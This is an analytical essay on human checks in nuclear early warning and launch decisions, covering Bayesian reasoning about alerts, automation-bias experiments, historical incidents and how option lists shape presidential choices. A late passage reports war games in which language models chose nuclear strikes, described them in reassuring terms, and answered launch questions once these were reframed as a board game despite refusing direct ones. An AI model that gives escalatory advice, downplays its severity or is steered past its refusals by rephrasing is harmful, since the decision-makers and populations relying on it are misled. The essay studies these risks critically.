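Bayes' rule is a shortcut for this calculation. The odds that an alert is real after the endorsement equal the odds before it multiplied by a factor, which is the share of real alerts the officer endorses divided by the share of false alerts he or she endorses. For A this factor is 99%/1%, or 99, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into 99 to 1,000. For B it is 99%/99%, or 1, so the odds do not change.

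B's endorsement provides no information. Yet A and B might sound the same on the telephone, and an exercise that included only real attacks would not reveal the difference, because both would give approval in 99% of cases.

A leader who mistakes B for A will think the chance of a real attack is about 9% when it is about 0.1%, an estimate ninety times too high. The leader might have been better off seeing only the alert and remembering how rarely alerts are real. In that case, the human in the loop has made the decision worse, even though they passed on the machine's report unchanged.

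Even among the alerts that A endorses, about ten out of eleven are false. A President who hears that an experienced officer has confirmed an attack would probably put the chance of a real attack much higher than 9%.

### Two people reading one screen

A second officer would make the endorsements much more reliable if he or she were as careful as A and made mistakes independently of A. The second officer would endorse only about 10 of the 1,000 false alerts that A endorsed, and about 98 of the 99 real ones. An alert that both officers endorsed would have a 91% chance of being real.

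Now suppose both officers look at the same screen, and A endorsed those 1,000 false alerts because the screen showed a convincing picture of an attack. The second officer sees the same picture and endorses them too. The chance that the alert is real remains 9%, even though the leader has heard two people confirm it. If the second officer catches half of A's mistakes, the chance rises only to about 16%.

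In 1979, any number of officers could have watched the training tape play and agreed that it showed an attack.

A group of Nobel laureates, whose declaration appears in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, called on nuclear-armed states to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. This would protect well against one reckless or confused person, but it would do little about a false warning unless the second person had another source of information. The laureates also wanted leaders to have more time to check whether their information is reliable, which would address a false warning more directly.

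The same problem arises with machines. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and different training data. This could catch a mistake that one system makes and the other doesn't. But if both systems received their data from the computer with the training tape, both would probably report an attack.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest measuring such risks with event trees, which engineers use for nuclear power stations. An event tree starts with a failure and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. In their example, an AI hallucinates threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data, or human operators may check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the data may lead to a strike recommendation. The risk from that first failure is the probability that every safeguard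 fails. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could aim to keep the risk of accidental launch from all causes below, say, one in 10 million per year.

The difficult part would be estimating the operators' failure rate. An engineer would need to know how often they miss the errors that the redundant systems have already missed, which are probably the most convincing ones, rather than how often they miss errors in general. If the operators see only what those systems display, that rate could be close to 100%, and the human branch of the tree would add almost no safety. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method has trouble with human and organisational factors.

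### How would a human know that the machine is wrong?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin raises the more basic objection that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against the truth. A leader at the end of a fully automated chain has no way to do that. Lin adds in a set of slides, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that when AI isn't working, "you often can't tell that it's not working".

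Lin is mostly thinking of leaders, but his objection also applies to the officers below them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, says that an AI warning system could reach false conclusions that look accurate, by a process nobody can observe. If so, telling an officer to "use judgment" before passing on an alert doesn't accomplish much, because the officer would have about three minutes to find a plausible-looking error without being able to check how the system reached it.

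One reply is that the officer doesn't need to understand the machine if there is another sensor to check the warning against. In 1979, people could doubt the warning without finding the training tape because the satellites showed no missiles. This seems to be the best answer to Lin, and the American rule requiring two independent kinds of sensor depends on the same reasoning.

But this check works only if the second sensor's data reaches a person separately. Lin argues that an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack. Software that fuses many sources into one picture, like the product that DIU requested, could therefore remove the check even while it improves the picture. Officers would need at least one source that had not passed through the software. Falcone and colleagues also mention that an attacker might fake signals on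 several systems at once, and the radars report too late to help with a first alert.

Another reply is that people know things that sensors can't detect, such as whether there is a crisis and whether the other side has any reason to attack. Unlike a second sensor, this knowledge affects the odds of an attack before the alert arrives. On a quiet day those odds might be 1 to 1,000, as in the invented example, and officer A's endorsement would then mean a 9% chance of attack. In a severe crisis they might be 1 to 10, and the same endorsement would mean a 91% chance.

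Political context can protect against a false alarm in peacetime and make one more dangerous in a crisis. In 1983 it was misleading. Matey-Coste writes that much of the Soviet leadership had come to think an American first strike was likely, so an officer who relied on politics alone might well have endorsed the alert that Petrov rejected. Petrov's best argument was about what a first strike would look like, which is a matter of military planning.

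Context can also be false. Erin Dumbacher warns in Foreign Affairs that a deepfake could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to strike first, according to a summary on the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* If a false alert followed, the fake video would make it more believable, and the two would look like independent evidence.

A machine could also report how uncertain it is. Lin lists communicating uncertainty among the problems that AI adds, and distinguishes statistical from epistemological uncertainty. Roughly, a system has statistical uncertainty when the case is of a familiar kind but the data are noisy, and epistemological uncertainty when the case may be unlike anything the system was built for. The Greenland figure of 99.9% could have been reasonable as a measure of statistical uncertainty and still have left out epistemological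 uncertainty.

Such figures are also hard to check. To find out whether "94%" means 94 times in 100, engineers need many cases in which they later learned the truth. They can get such cases from test launches but not from nuclear war. Falcone and colleagues expect developers to fill the gap with simulations, which depend on what intelligence agencies know about foreign missiles. Like Scharre, they also worry that a good record in peacetime would lead people to trust a system too much. Reported uncertainty is therefore much more helpful for questions such as whether an object is a missile than for whether a war has started.

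Lin doesn't rule out AI here, but he lists conditions that make it less risky, including that humans have time to review its output and that someone can check that output against the truth. In a tentative table, he finds that the decision on nuclear use meets neither condition. Situation monitoring, which includes missile warning, meets the first and usually the second. That may be right for most monitoring, which is done daily at an ordinary pace. But it seems too generous for an alert that crews must assess in three minutes and may be unable to confirm or rule out with certainty until warheads land or fail to land.

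Lin's objection is correct about an officer who has only the machine's output. Such an officer cannot honestly endorse anything, and should say so. The objection is weaker against an officer who has other evidence. That officer doesn't have to prove the machine wrong, only to find and report something that makes the alert noticeably more or less likely to be true.

The officer might also be able to pass on the alert first and check it afterwards. Falcone and colleagues want the United States to adopt "decide under attack", in which a President could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. In their story, this lets Nichols report the alert immediately and keep verifying it, without fearing that a correction would come too late. Under launch on warning, he may have only one chance to assess the alert correctly.

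### When the human is the problem

The human could also be the source of error, although so far the machine has been wrong and the human has been the safeguard. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a view he says few people hold. On this view, algorithms might be especially good at early warning because they process information faster than people do, and leaders with more time might make better choices. If that is right, a person between the machine and the leader could make a good estimate worse.

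Suppose a program reports a 2% chance that an event is an attack, and its estimates are sound, so about 2 in 100 such events are attacks. The officer has to report no, medium or high confidence. Reporting "no confidence" feels reckless when the event might be a nuclear attack, so the officer reports "medium". The President never hears about the 2% and imagines something closer to 50%. Nobody has lied, and the officer has even been cautious, but the President now believes an attack is about 25 times as likely as it is.

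An officer can also distort a recommendation by trusting the algorithm too little. The podcast's page at the Texas National Security Review lists automation bias alongside algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's own guess. After a year of false alarms, an officer could turn a sound estimate of 60% into "probably another glitch". Saltini and Pan note that operators who distrust an AI may hesitate when speed is critical, and that too much or too little trust can skew decisions even when the AI works as intended.

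These drawbacks are real only if the machine's estimate is sound, and for nuclear attacks nobody can show that in advance. The case against a human filter is therefore stronger for physical questions, such as where a missile is likely to land, than for whether a country has decided to attack. Even where the estimate is good, the officer could stay and report it separately from his or her own opinion, so that neither replaces the other.

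### What should the leader be told?

Depp and Scharre ask how much of the underlying data people should have to review when an algorithm makes a recommendation. The answer should differ by rank. A warning officer needs the raw data to check the recommendation. A President with six minutes and no training in infrared imagery would gain nothing from it and could lose a minute or two reviewing it. Slovic and Lin worry that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots in a crisis as well as flood them with information, so showing a President more data would probably not help.

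The machine's result is much shorter than its data, so a briefer can give it to a leader aloud, without a screen. The briefer might say, "The satellite software reports five launches. Nobody has confirmed them. If they are real, radar should see them in four minutes." This takes about ten seconds of a briefing that may last a minute, or only thirty seconds at worst. From it, the President learns what the machine reported, what people have added, and when better evidence should arrive. It would also help distinguish officer A from officer B, who would have no check to describe.

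There are reasonable objections to telling leaders that a result came from a machine. Almost every missile warning involves software, so a label saying "AI was used" could appear on nearly everything, and people would soon stop noticing it. A President who dislikes AI could also dismiss a sound warning because of the label. To be useful, the disclosure would need to be more specific, identifying which claim the machine produced and what evidence, if any, independently supports it.

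Disclosure matters even more for a recommendation to strike. A second sensor can confirm that missiles are in the air, but it can't show which strike option is wisest, because that depends on how many deaths are acceptable, what the enemy will do next, and what the war is supposed to achieve. When a general says "I recommend the third option", a President will assume that the general has weighed these things. If the general is only reading out a program's ranking, the President lacks the second opinion that the general seemed to provide.

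A President who knew that a program had produced the ranking could ask what the general would have recommended without it. A general who had considered the options could answer in a sentence or two, and might disagree with the program. If the general could not answer, he or she would only have passed on the program's recommendation. The President might still follow it, but would know that no adviser had yet judged it.

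Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI would cover only some of these cases. The program that mistook the Moon for a missile attack was not generative AI, and neither are the systems that classify tracks or might one day rank targets. To protect the President's judgment, a rule would have to apply to any machine recommendation that no person had checked, including those from old or simple machines.

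## How well do people check machine advice?

When a leader hears that an officer has confirmed an alert, the leader needs to know whether that officer is careful, like Officer A, or approves almost everything, like Officer B. Researchers have studied much the same question by giving volunteers a military task, offering them advice that was sometimes wrong, and counting how often they followed it.

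### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide and part of each aircraft was hidden.

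After most answers, a "team member" offered a second opinion, and the participant could change their answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

The researchers expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as knowledge of it increases. Someone who knows nothing about AI may distrust it, someone who knows a little may trust it too much, and someone who knows a lot has learned where it fails. They scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, exposure to the subject and practical experience. The results fit the theory. The chance that a person switched after advice from the algorithm was 20% at the lowest score, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest.

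The right-hand end of that curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that could go up to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching also doesn't always show automation bias, since a person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches made by those with little AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. So knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to take, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

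Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score.

### The cadets

Members of the public are a poor stand-in for a warning crew. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer.

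| | Young public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Took the algorithm's advice when it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Agreement minus disagreement that AI is more accurate than humans | +26.6 points | −6.9 points |

The adjusted rates account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets took wrong advice less than half as often as the young public, which Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute to military education, including West Point's teaching about AI. But the cadets still accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations when the picture in front of them showed the evidence against the advice.

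The two groups differed in more than their education. The cadets took the test three years later, when people had much more experience with AI tools. They were all at an American academy and mostly men, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft. There were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have no judgment of their own to weigh against bad advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill.

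Knowledge of AI did not predict who would take wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from the public. This casts some doubt on the earlier curve, although the later analysis covered only 870 rounds and tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curved one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a course on AI would by itself turn an Officer B into an Officer A.

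### Rejecting good advice

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The 45% is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it. Their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what one would get by including every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the algorithm's answer matched the person's first answer. If those rounds were included, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as having rejected good advice, and the experiment wouldn't show how often people rejected good advice that they needed.

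The same counting would make the rates for wrong advice somewhat too low, because some people had already made the algorithm's mistake and could not switch to it. It would not weaken the comparison between the groups, because the cadets were probably right more often at first, so wrong advice could mislead them more often.

Ignoring the adviser was also a good strategy in this experiment. Its advice was randomly right or wrong, each about half the time, which made it worthless in a task with two answers. The participants didn't know this. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who kept an answer may have been confident in it without distrusting the algorithm.

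In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Simply teaching officers to distrust machines would make this kind of mistake more likely. At a tense time, a nuclear warning officer might overrule software that had correctly identified a rocket as a satellite launch.

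### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. A Patriot's computer tracks objects in the sky and helps tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn write that both functions failed. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and got worse because the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

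The crews did not catch the error in time, and people often cite the accidents as examples of automation bias. But if relying on the automated settings was normal practice, an operator who did so was doing the job as taught. Testing operators one by one would not have found the fault. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible for the procedures are at fault.

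They see Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, in a similar way. Citing later reporting, they think the first accounts, in which operators had only seconds to decide on a target, were probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, requiring more confidence would have changed more than slowing the operators down.

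Having too few staff can weaken checking, just as a bad procedure can. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that helps find and identify targets. Using it, twenty people in one Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the smaller team handles as many targets, each member has about a hundred times as many to check, so the checking can get worse even if nobody on the team is gullible.

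### What would make people check better?

One common proposal is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Everyone in both aircraft experiments did this, so the 18% and 8% error rates come from people who already had this protection. Because no group saw the advice first, the experiments can't show how much it helped. A warning officer whose screen opens with the software's label and a score of 94% doesn't have this protection. Asking the officer to enter a first impression before the score appears would take a few seconds of the three minutes available, and would at least leave a record of what the officer thought without the software.

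Another proposal is to tell people how reliable the machine is. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Trained people therefore seem to take such information into account. It did not help the cadets, because the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the untested ones. Any warning software the military adopts will presumably have passed its tests, and if officers react like the cadets, they will rely on it more because it passed. Whether they should depends on whether the tests resembled a real attack.

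A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. It found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. This makes sense, since an explanation from the same software isn't an independent source of information.

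Commanders could also plant errors in training. One purpose would be to find out which officers check the machine's output, but this would take dozens of planted errors per officer. Suppose an officer faces three a year. Someone who accepts 18% of wrong outputs, as the young public did, will catch all three 55% of the time (0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82). Someone who accepts 8%, as the cadets did, will catch all three 78% of the time. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of officer this was.

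The other purpose of planted errors is to keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People can therefore check software less carefully when it is more accurate. Planted errors might counteract this by reminding officers that the software can fail, but officers who see many of them may come to assume that any strange alert is another test, even when the alert is real.

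### When the advice favours escalation

Checking matters more if the advice tends to be wrong in one direction. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No people took part, so the games are evidence of what such models might advise, but not of whether anybody would follow the advice.

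At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%), according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (2026). The figure may be slightly high because Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. His scale places threats to destroy cities above that level, so he may have counted a side that threatened without firing.

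All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated its choice to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

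For anyone who has to check a model's advice, the most worrying result is how much GPT-5.2 changed under a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A person who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called it cautious, and its opponents also misjudged it. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of not following through on its threats, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons that turn. Officers would get to know a model through routine work and exercises, and might first see it face a serious deadline in a real crisis.

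People checking the advice would not necessarily recognize the danger from its wording. In that game, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The game's accident rule then escalated the strikes to all-out war.

#### Did the rules of the game cause this?

The game's rules probably encouraged escalation to some extent, so a model that escalated was partly just playing well. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games, could only make an action more extreme. The victory conditions did not include the number of deaths. In one scenario, both models received instructions that whoever struck first "will likely survive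 and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

A related objection is that Payne's Cold War setting primed the models. Payne replies that the same setting produced very different games. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. So the rules did not force the models to escalate, but the rules may still have affected how often they escalated. Testing this would require running the same models under rules that reward restraint.

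The deadline result has a similar weakness. The scenarios with deadlines were different stories from those without, and two of them involved an imminent nuclear attack or the destruction of the regime. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the rules. Language models are trained on published text, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. The public record used to train the models is therefore one-sided. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models but little evidence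 of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

If a model's advice is skewed because the text it was trained on was skewed, the person receiving the advice still has to notice. There is some evidence of such a skew. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

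#### Newer models

Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models soon and said some follow-up work was already under way. It is unclear whether any newer model has been tested in his game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), published in August, tested nine models using a different game to measure whether the language of the prompt affects the decision to launch. Launching was always the best move under that game's rules, so it did not indicate recklessness.

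Several of the models refused to answer when the researchers asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. An analyst who got a refusal might conclude that the model was safely cautious about nuclear weapons, even though it would give a recommendation to a colleague who phrased the request differently.

### From the laboratory to a nuclear warning

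The biggest difference between these experiments and a missile warning may be how often the machine is wrong. Each cadet saw about four wrong recommendations in a survey that typically took twelve minutes, while a warning officer might not see one false report of an attack in a whole career. The misplaced trust that Falcone and colleagues worry about could build up over such a long period without a false report.

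Suppose that software has judged 10,000 harmless events without a false alarm. As a rule of thumb, one can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 3 in 10,000. If it judges 1,000 events a year, a rate just under that limit would still produce a false alarm about every three years. The record contains no attacks, so it cannot show whether the software would recognise one.

The experiments also measured the easiest kind of checking. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because the picture no longer contained the answer, so participants could not verify the advice. An officer with a new satellite alert and no radar data yet is in much the same position as those participants. The 8% rate for the cadets measures how often people overlook evidence in front of them, so it would be a mistake to apply it to people who have nothing to check the advice against.

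People can also fail to act because a machine gives no alert, which in missile warning means missing an attack. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this in their experiments because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

Stress could either increase or decrease people's reliance on machine advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, and other research in which time pressure makes people rely on them more. In their own data, people were three to four percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. A nuclear alert combines very high stakes with very little time, and no experiment with aircraft pictures can show which effect would be stronger.

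How people respond to machine advice may also depend on their role. Kahn and colleagues mention a consistent finding that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are the same. A warning officer routinely passes alerts on, so stopping one is an unusual act that somebody may have to answer for, while for a President the unusual act is launching. The same tendency could therefore lead the officer to pass on a false alarm and the President to hold back.

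These experiments also tested people one at a time, but crews work in teams under a commander and follow procedures for what to trust. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams next, as well as serving officers in the middle or late stages of their careers. Exercises with real warning crews would be better still, especially if the organisers planted errors in the software and gave only some crews an independent source to check against. That would show how much the second source helps, but not how people behave when they believe the missiles are real. The only people who have been in that position faced the false alarms of the Cold War, and there are too few of them to calculate a rate.

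## Is it still a human decision if most of it was settled in advance?

The President is further from the sensors than any warning officer and depends even more on other people's work. By the time the call comes, planners have chosen the targets, assigned the weapons and written the options, in some cases years earlier. The President may reject all of these options but has no time to develop new ones.

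### How planners make an option

The current American plans are secret, but the general sequence is well known:

1. The President signs guidance on what the nuclear forces must be able to do. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions.
2. Planners at STRATCOM pick targets that serve those aims, such as missile silos, bases and command posts.
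3. They assign weapons to each target and set the timing, so that one explosion doesn't destroy the next warhead.
4. They estimate the chance of destroying each target and the likely number of deaths.
5. They group the strikes into options, which lawyers review.
6. Staff reduce the options to a short list and a briefing that an officer can give in about a minute.

A choice at any of these steps can change the options the President later has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the instructions require a 90% chance of destroying a certain silo. A warhead has an 80% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 90% chance of destroying the silo. One warhead therefore gives a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9), so the planners have to assign two, which give 92% if they fail independently. If the instructions required only 70%, one warhead would be enough, and fewer people in the nearest town would die. A President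 who picks the option called "silos only" will probably never hear about the 90% requirement.

### What a list can do

Suppose planners could offer five responses in a crisis: wait for confirmation, strike one remote base (20,000 deaths), strike the enemy's silos (2 million), strike the silos and command posts (8 million), or strike everything (40 million). A briefer has time to read out only three. One briefer reads "everything", then "silos and command posts" (marked as recommended), then "silos only". Another reads "wait", then "one remote base" (marked as recommended), then "silos only".

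| How the President chooses | Deaths after the first briefing | Deaths after the second briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the least deadly option listed | 2 million | None |
| Follows the recommendation | 8 million | 20,000 |
| Runs out of time and takes the first option | 40 million | None |

Both briefers told the truth, and the President could have refused every option. "Silos only" is the mildest choice on one list and the most destructive on the other. A planner who knew how a President tends to choose could largely determine the result, and so could a program that ranked the options, even if nobody intended it to.

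*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes an experiment that measured such an effect. In autumn 2024, 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Most versions stated how many troops the United States would lose in the ground war. Participants chose between continuing the war and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. A randomly chosen half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half were told it would kill 2 million. Later, everyone saw both strikes and the ground war side by side and chose again.

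| Strike offered at first | Chose it | Chose either strike from the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Consistent preferences can explain some of the rise in the second row. Someone who believes that ending the war justifies 100,000 deaths but not 2 million would refuse at first and accept when the smaller strike appeared. But participants were assigned to the two groups at random, and both groups ended up with the same three options, so consistent preferences should have produced about the same final figure in each. With well over a thousand people in each group, the gap of almost eight points is too large to be luck. It seems to come from having seen the deadlier strike first, and one participant who switched called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

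The researchers had also expected the reverse, that adding the 2-million strike would make the 100,000 strike more attractive to people who had already seen it. Marketers call this a decoy effect. It barely happened, partly because some people switched to the larger strike. So planners cannot make any option acceptable just by putting a worse one next to it.

This online survey set no deadline and asked about using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It shows how ordinary people respond to lists of options, but a President under attack would have other things to consider. Still, Daniel Post, who worked on the research and once advised STRATCOM on nuclear strikes, thinks presidents are open to the same influence. He told Scientific American that one can make nuclear use more likely "just by listing different options" (*In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly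 Suggestible*).

The same article describes a survey experiment by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, in which more people declined to launch when the list of options explicitly included not launching. The people who changed were mostly those who would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that they wanted to refuse but did not think of it under pressure. She wants every briefing to present not launching as prominently as the strikes. The article gives no percentages, so it is unclear how much this would change, but presenting the extra option would take a few seconds.

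### Fifteen minutes as President

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, of a peace research institute in Hamburg, put people in the President's role using their virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card with the President's codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them, says they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. They ran one experiment and two rounds of controlled observation.

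Participants in the simulation take the oath of office and then learn that nuclear missiles are on their way. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a notice from Kütt's institute, they have 15 minutes to respond, more than twice as long as a real President would have by Blair's account. The journalist Julian Borger tried the simulation and, in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021), describes three sheets of paper on the desk with options that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. He found it hard to take in the details because people were shouting at him through an earpiece and from screens.

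Kütt told Borger that most participants chose an option that escalated the conflict and that very few declined to respond. Annelise Riles, who profiled Weiner in her newsletter, says two-thirds launched. The two accounts may cover different groups of participants, or some people may have responded without launching. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), but the entry lists no published paper. Until someone publishes a full count, we can probably say no more than that most people launched.

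In a seminar announcement, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security said the results cast doubt on whether any President would make a rational decision with missiles on the way. That may be right, but the launches alone don't prove it, since someone could calmly decide that an attack calls for retaliation. The interviews are better evidence because they can show whether people understood what they had chosen. The simulation also gave participants a list whose mildest option killed at least five million people. Going by Weiner's survey, some of them might have held back if a fourth sheet had stated that they could.

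### Does the planning count as deliberation?

A President who picks from such a list has the authority to refuse, can change the outcome by refusing, and is accountable for the decision. The conditions of time, competence and independent information are less well met. In six minutes, a President can consider whether to strike at all, and perhaps whether to strike heavily or lightly, but has no time to ask why a target is on the list or to check an estimate of deaths against other information.

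Defenders of the system can reply that those minutes come at the end of a long human deliberation. Officers, civilians and lawyers have spent months on the options, in calm conditions and under guidance that a President signed. Few people would want a President to invent a nuclear strike in six minutes. Similarly, a hospital team treating a cardiac arrest follows a protocol that other doctors wrote, and patients are safer because nobody improvises.

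This is a good defence of preparing options, but planners can only deliberate about kinds of attack. They can decide in advance which silos to strike if Russia launches, but somebody still has to judge at the time whether a particular warning is real and whether the Russian leadership ordered the launch.

The defence also depends on whose deliberation it was, as Harry Truman's experience shows. Truman learned of the atomic bomb project only after becoming President in April 1945. Knight-Boyle writes that at his first full briefing, Truman read a memo by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves opened by presenting the bomb as a weapon that should help win the war faster and save American lives. Further on, he wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" and that the first crews were about to leave for their overseas base, but he did not ask Truman in the memo whether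 to use the bomb.

In July, Groves drafted a directive to drop the first bomb on one of four cities after about 3 August, and further bombs as soon as they were ready. The Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved it. This meant the second bomb needed no new decision from anyone in Washington. Truman insisted in his memoirs that the final decision had been his. Some historians conclude that he mostly inherited it, though Knight-Boyle adds that he could have stopped the bombings and chose not to.

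People had deliberated for years before Hiroshima, so no machine made the decision, but Truman, who held the authority, took little part in that deliberation. A modern President could avoid his position by going through the options in peacetime, asking why each is there and having some of them changed. The choice in a crisis would then draw on the President's own earlier judgment. A President who first sees the options during an attack relies almost entirely on the planners' judgment.

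Faster planning could further weaken the argument that pre-planned options rest on months of human thought. General Cotton hoped that software would help produce options in a couple of minutes. Those options might fit the crisis better than ones from an old plan, but people would have had far less time to think about them.

### The Prime Minister's letters

British prime ministers settle part of the decision even earlier. Soon after taking office, each one handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. The letter stays in a safe on board. A commander opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British state and killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to stand in. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

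The public does not know what instructions British prime ministers have given submarine commanders in their letters of last resort. Published accounts usually mention four possibilities: retaliate, do not retaliate, place the submarine under an ally's command, or use your own judgment.

A Prime Minister writing this letter has far more time than an American President under attack, and can take advice or think it over, but doesn't know the circumstances in which it would be used. The letter has to cover a war that hasn't started, against an enemy the writer may not be able to name, for reasons nobody yet knows. If a conventional war had escalated by mistake, or the attacker's own government had already fallen, the writer might have wanted something different, but would no longer be there to change the instructions.

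The commander, by contrast, knows something about the case but has no say in the policy, unless the letter says to use his or her own judgment. Before opening the safe, the commander has to decide whether Britain has really been destroyed, using whatever broadcasts and signals still reach the submarine. So even a letter that simply says "retaliate" leaves the commander with a hard judgment. A commander who mistakes a communications failure for the country's destruction will carry out the letter in a situation the Prime Minister never meant it for.

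### Perimeter

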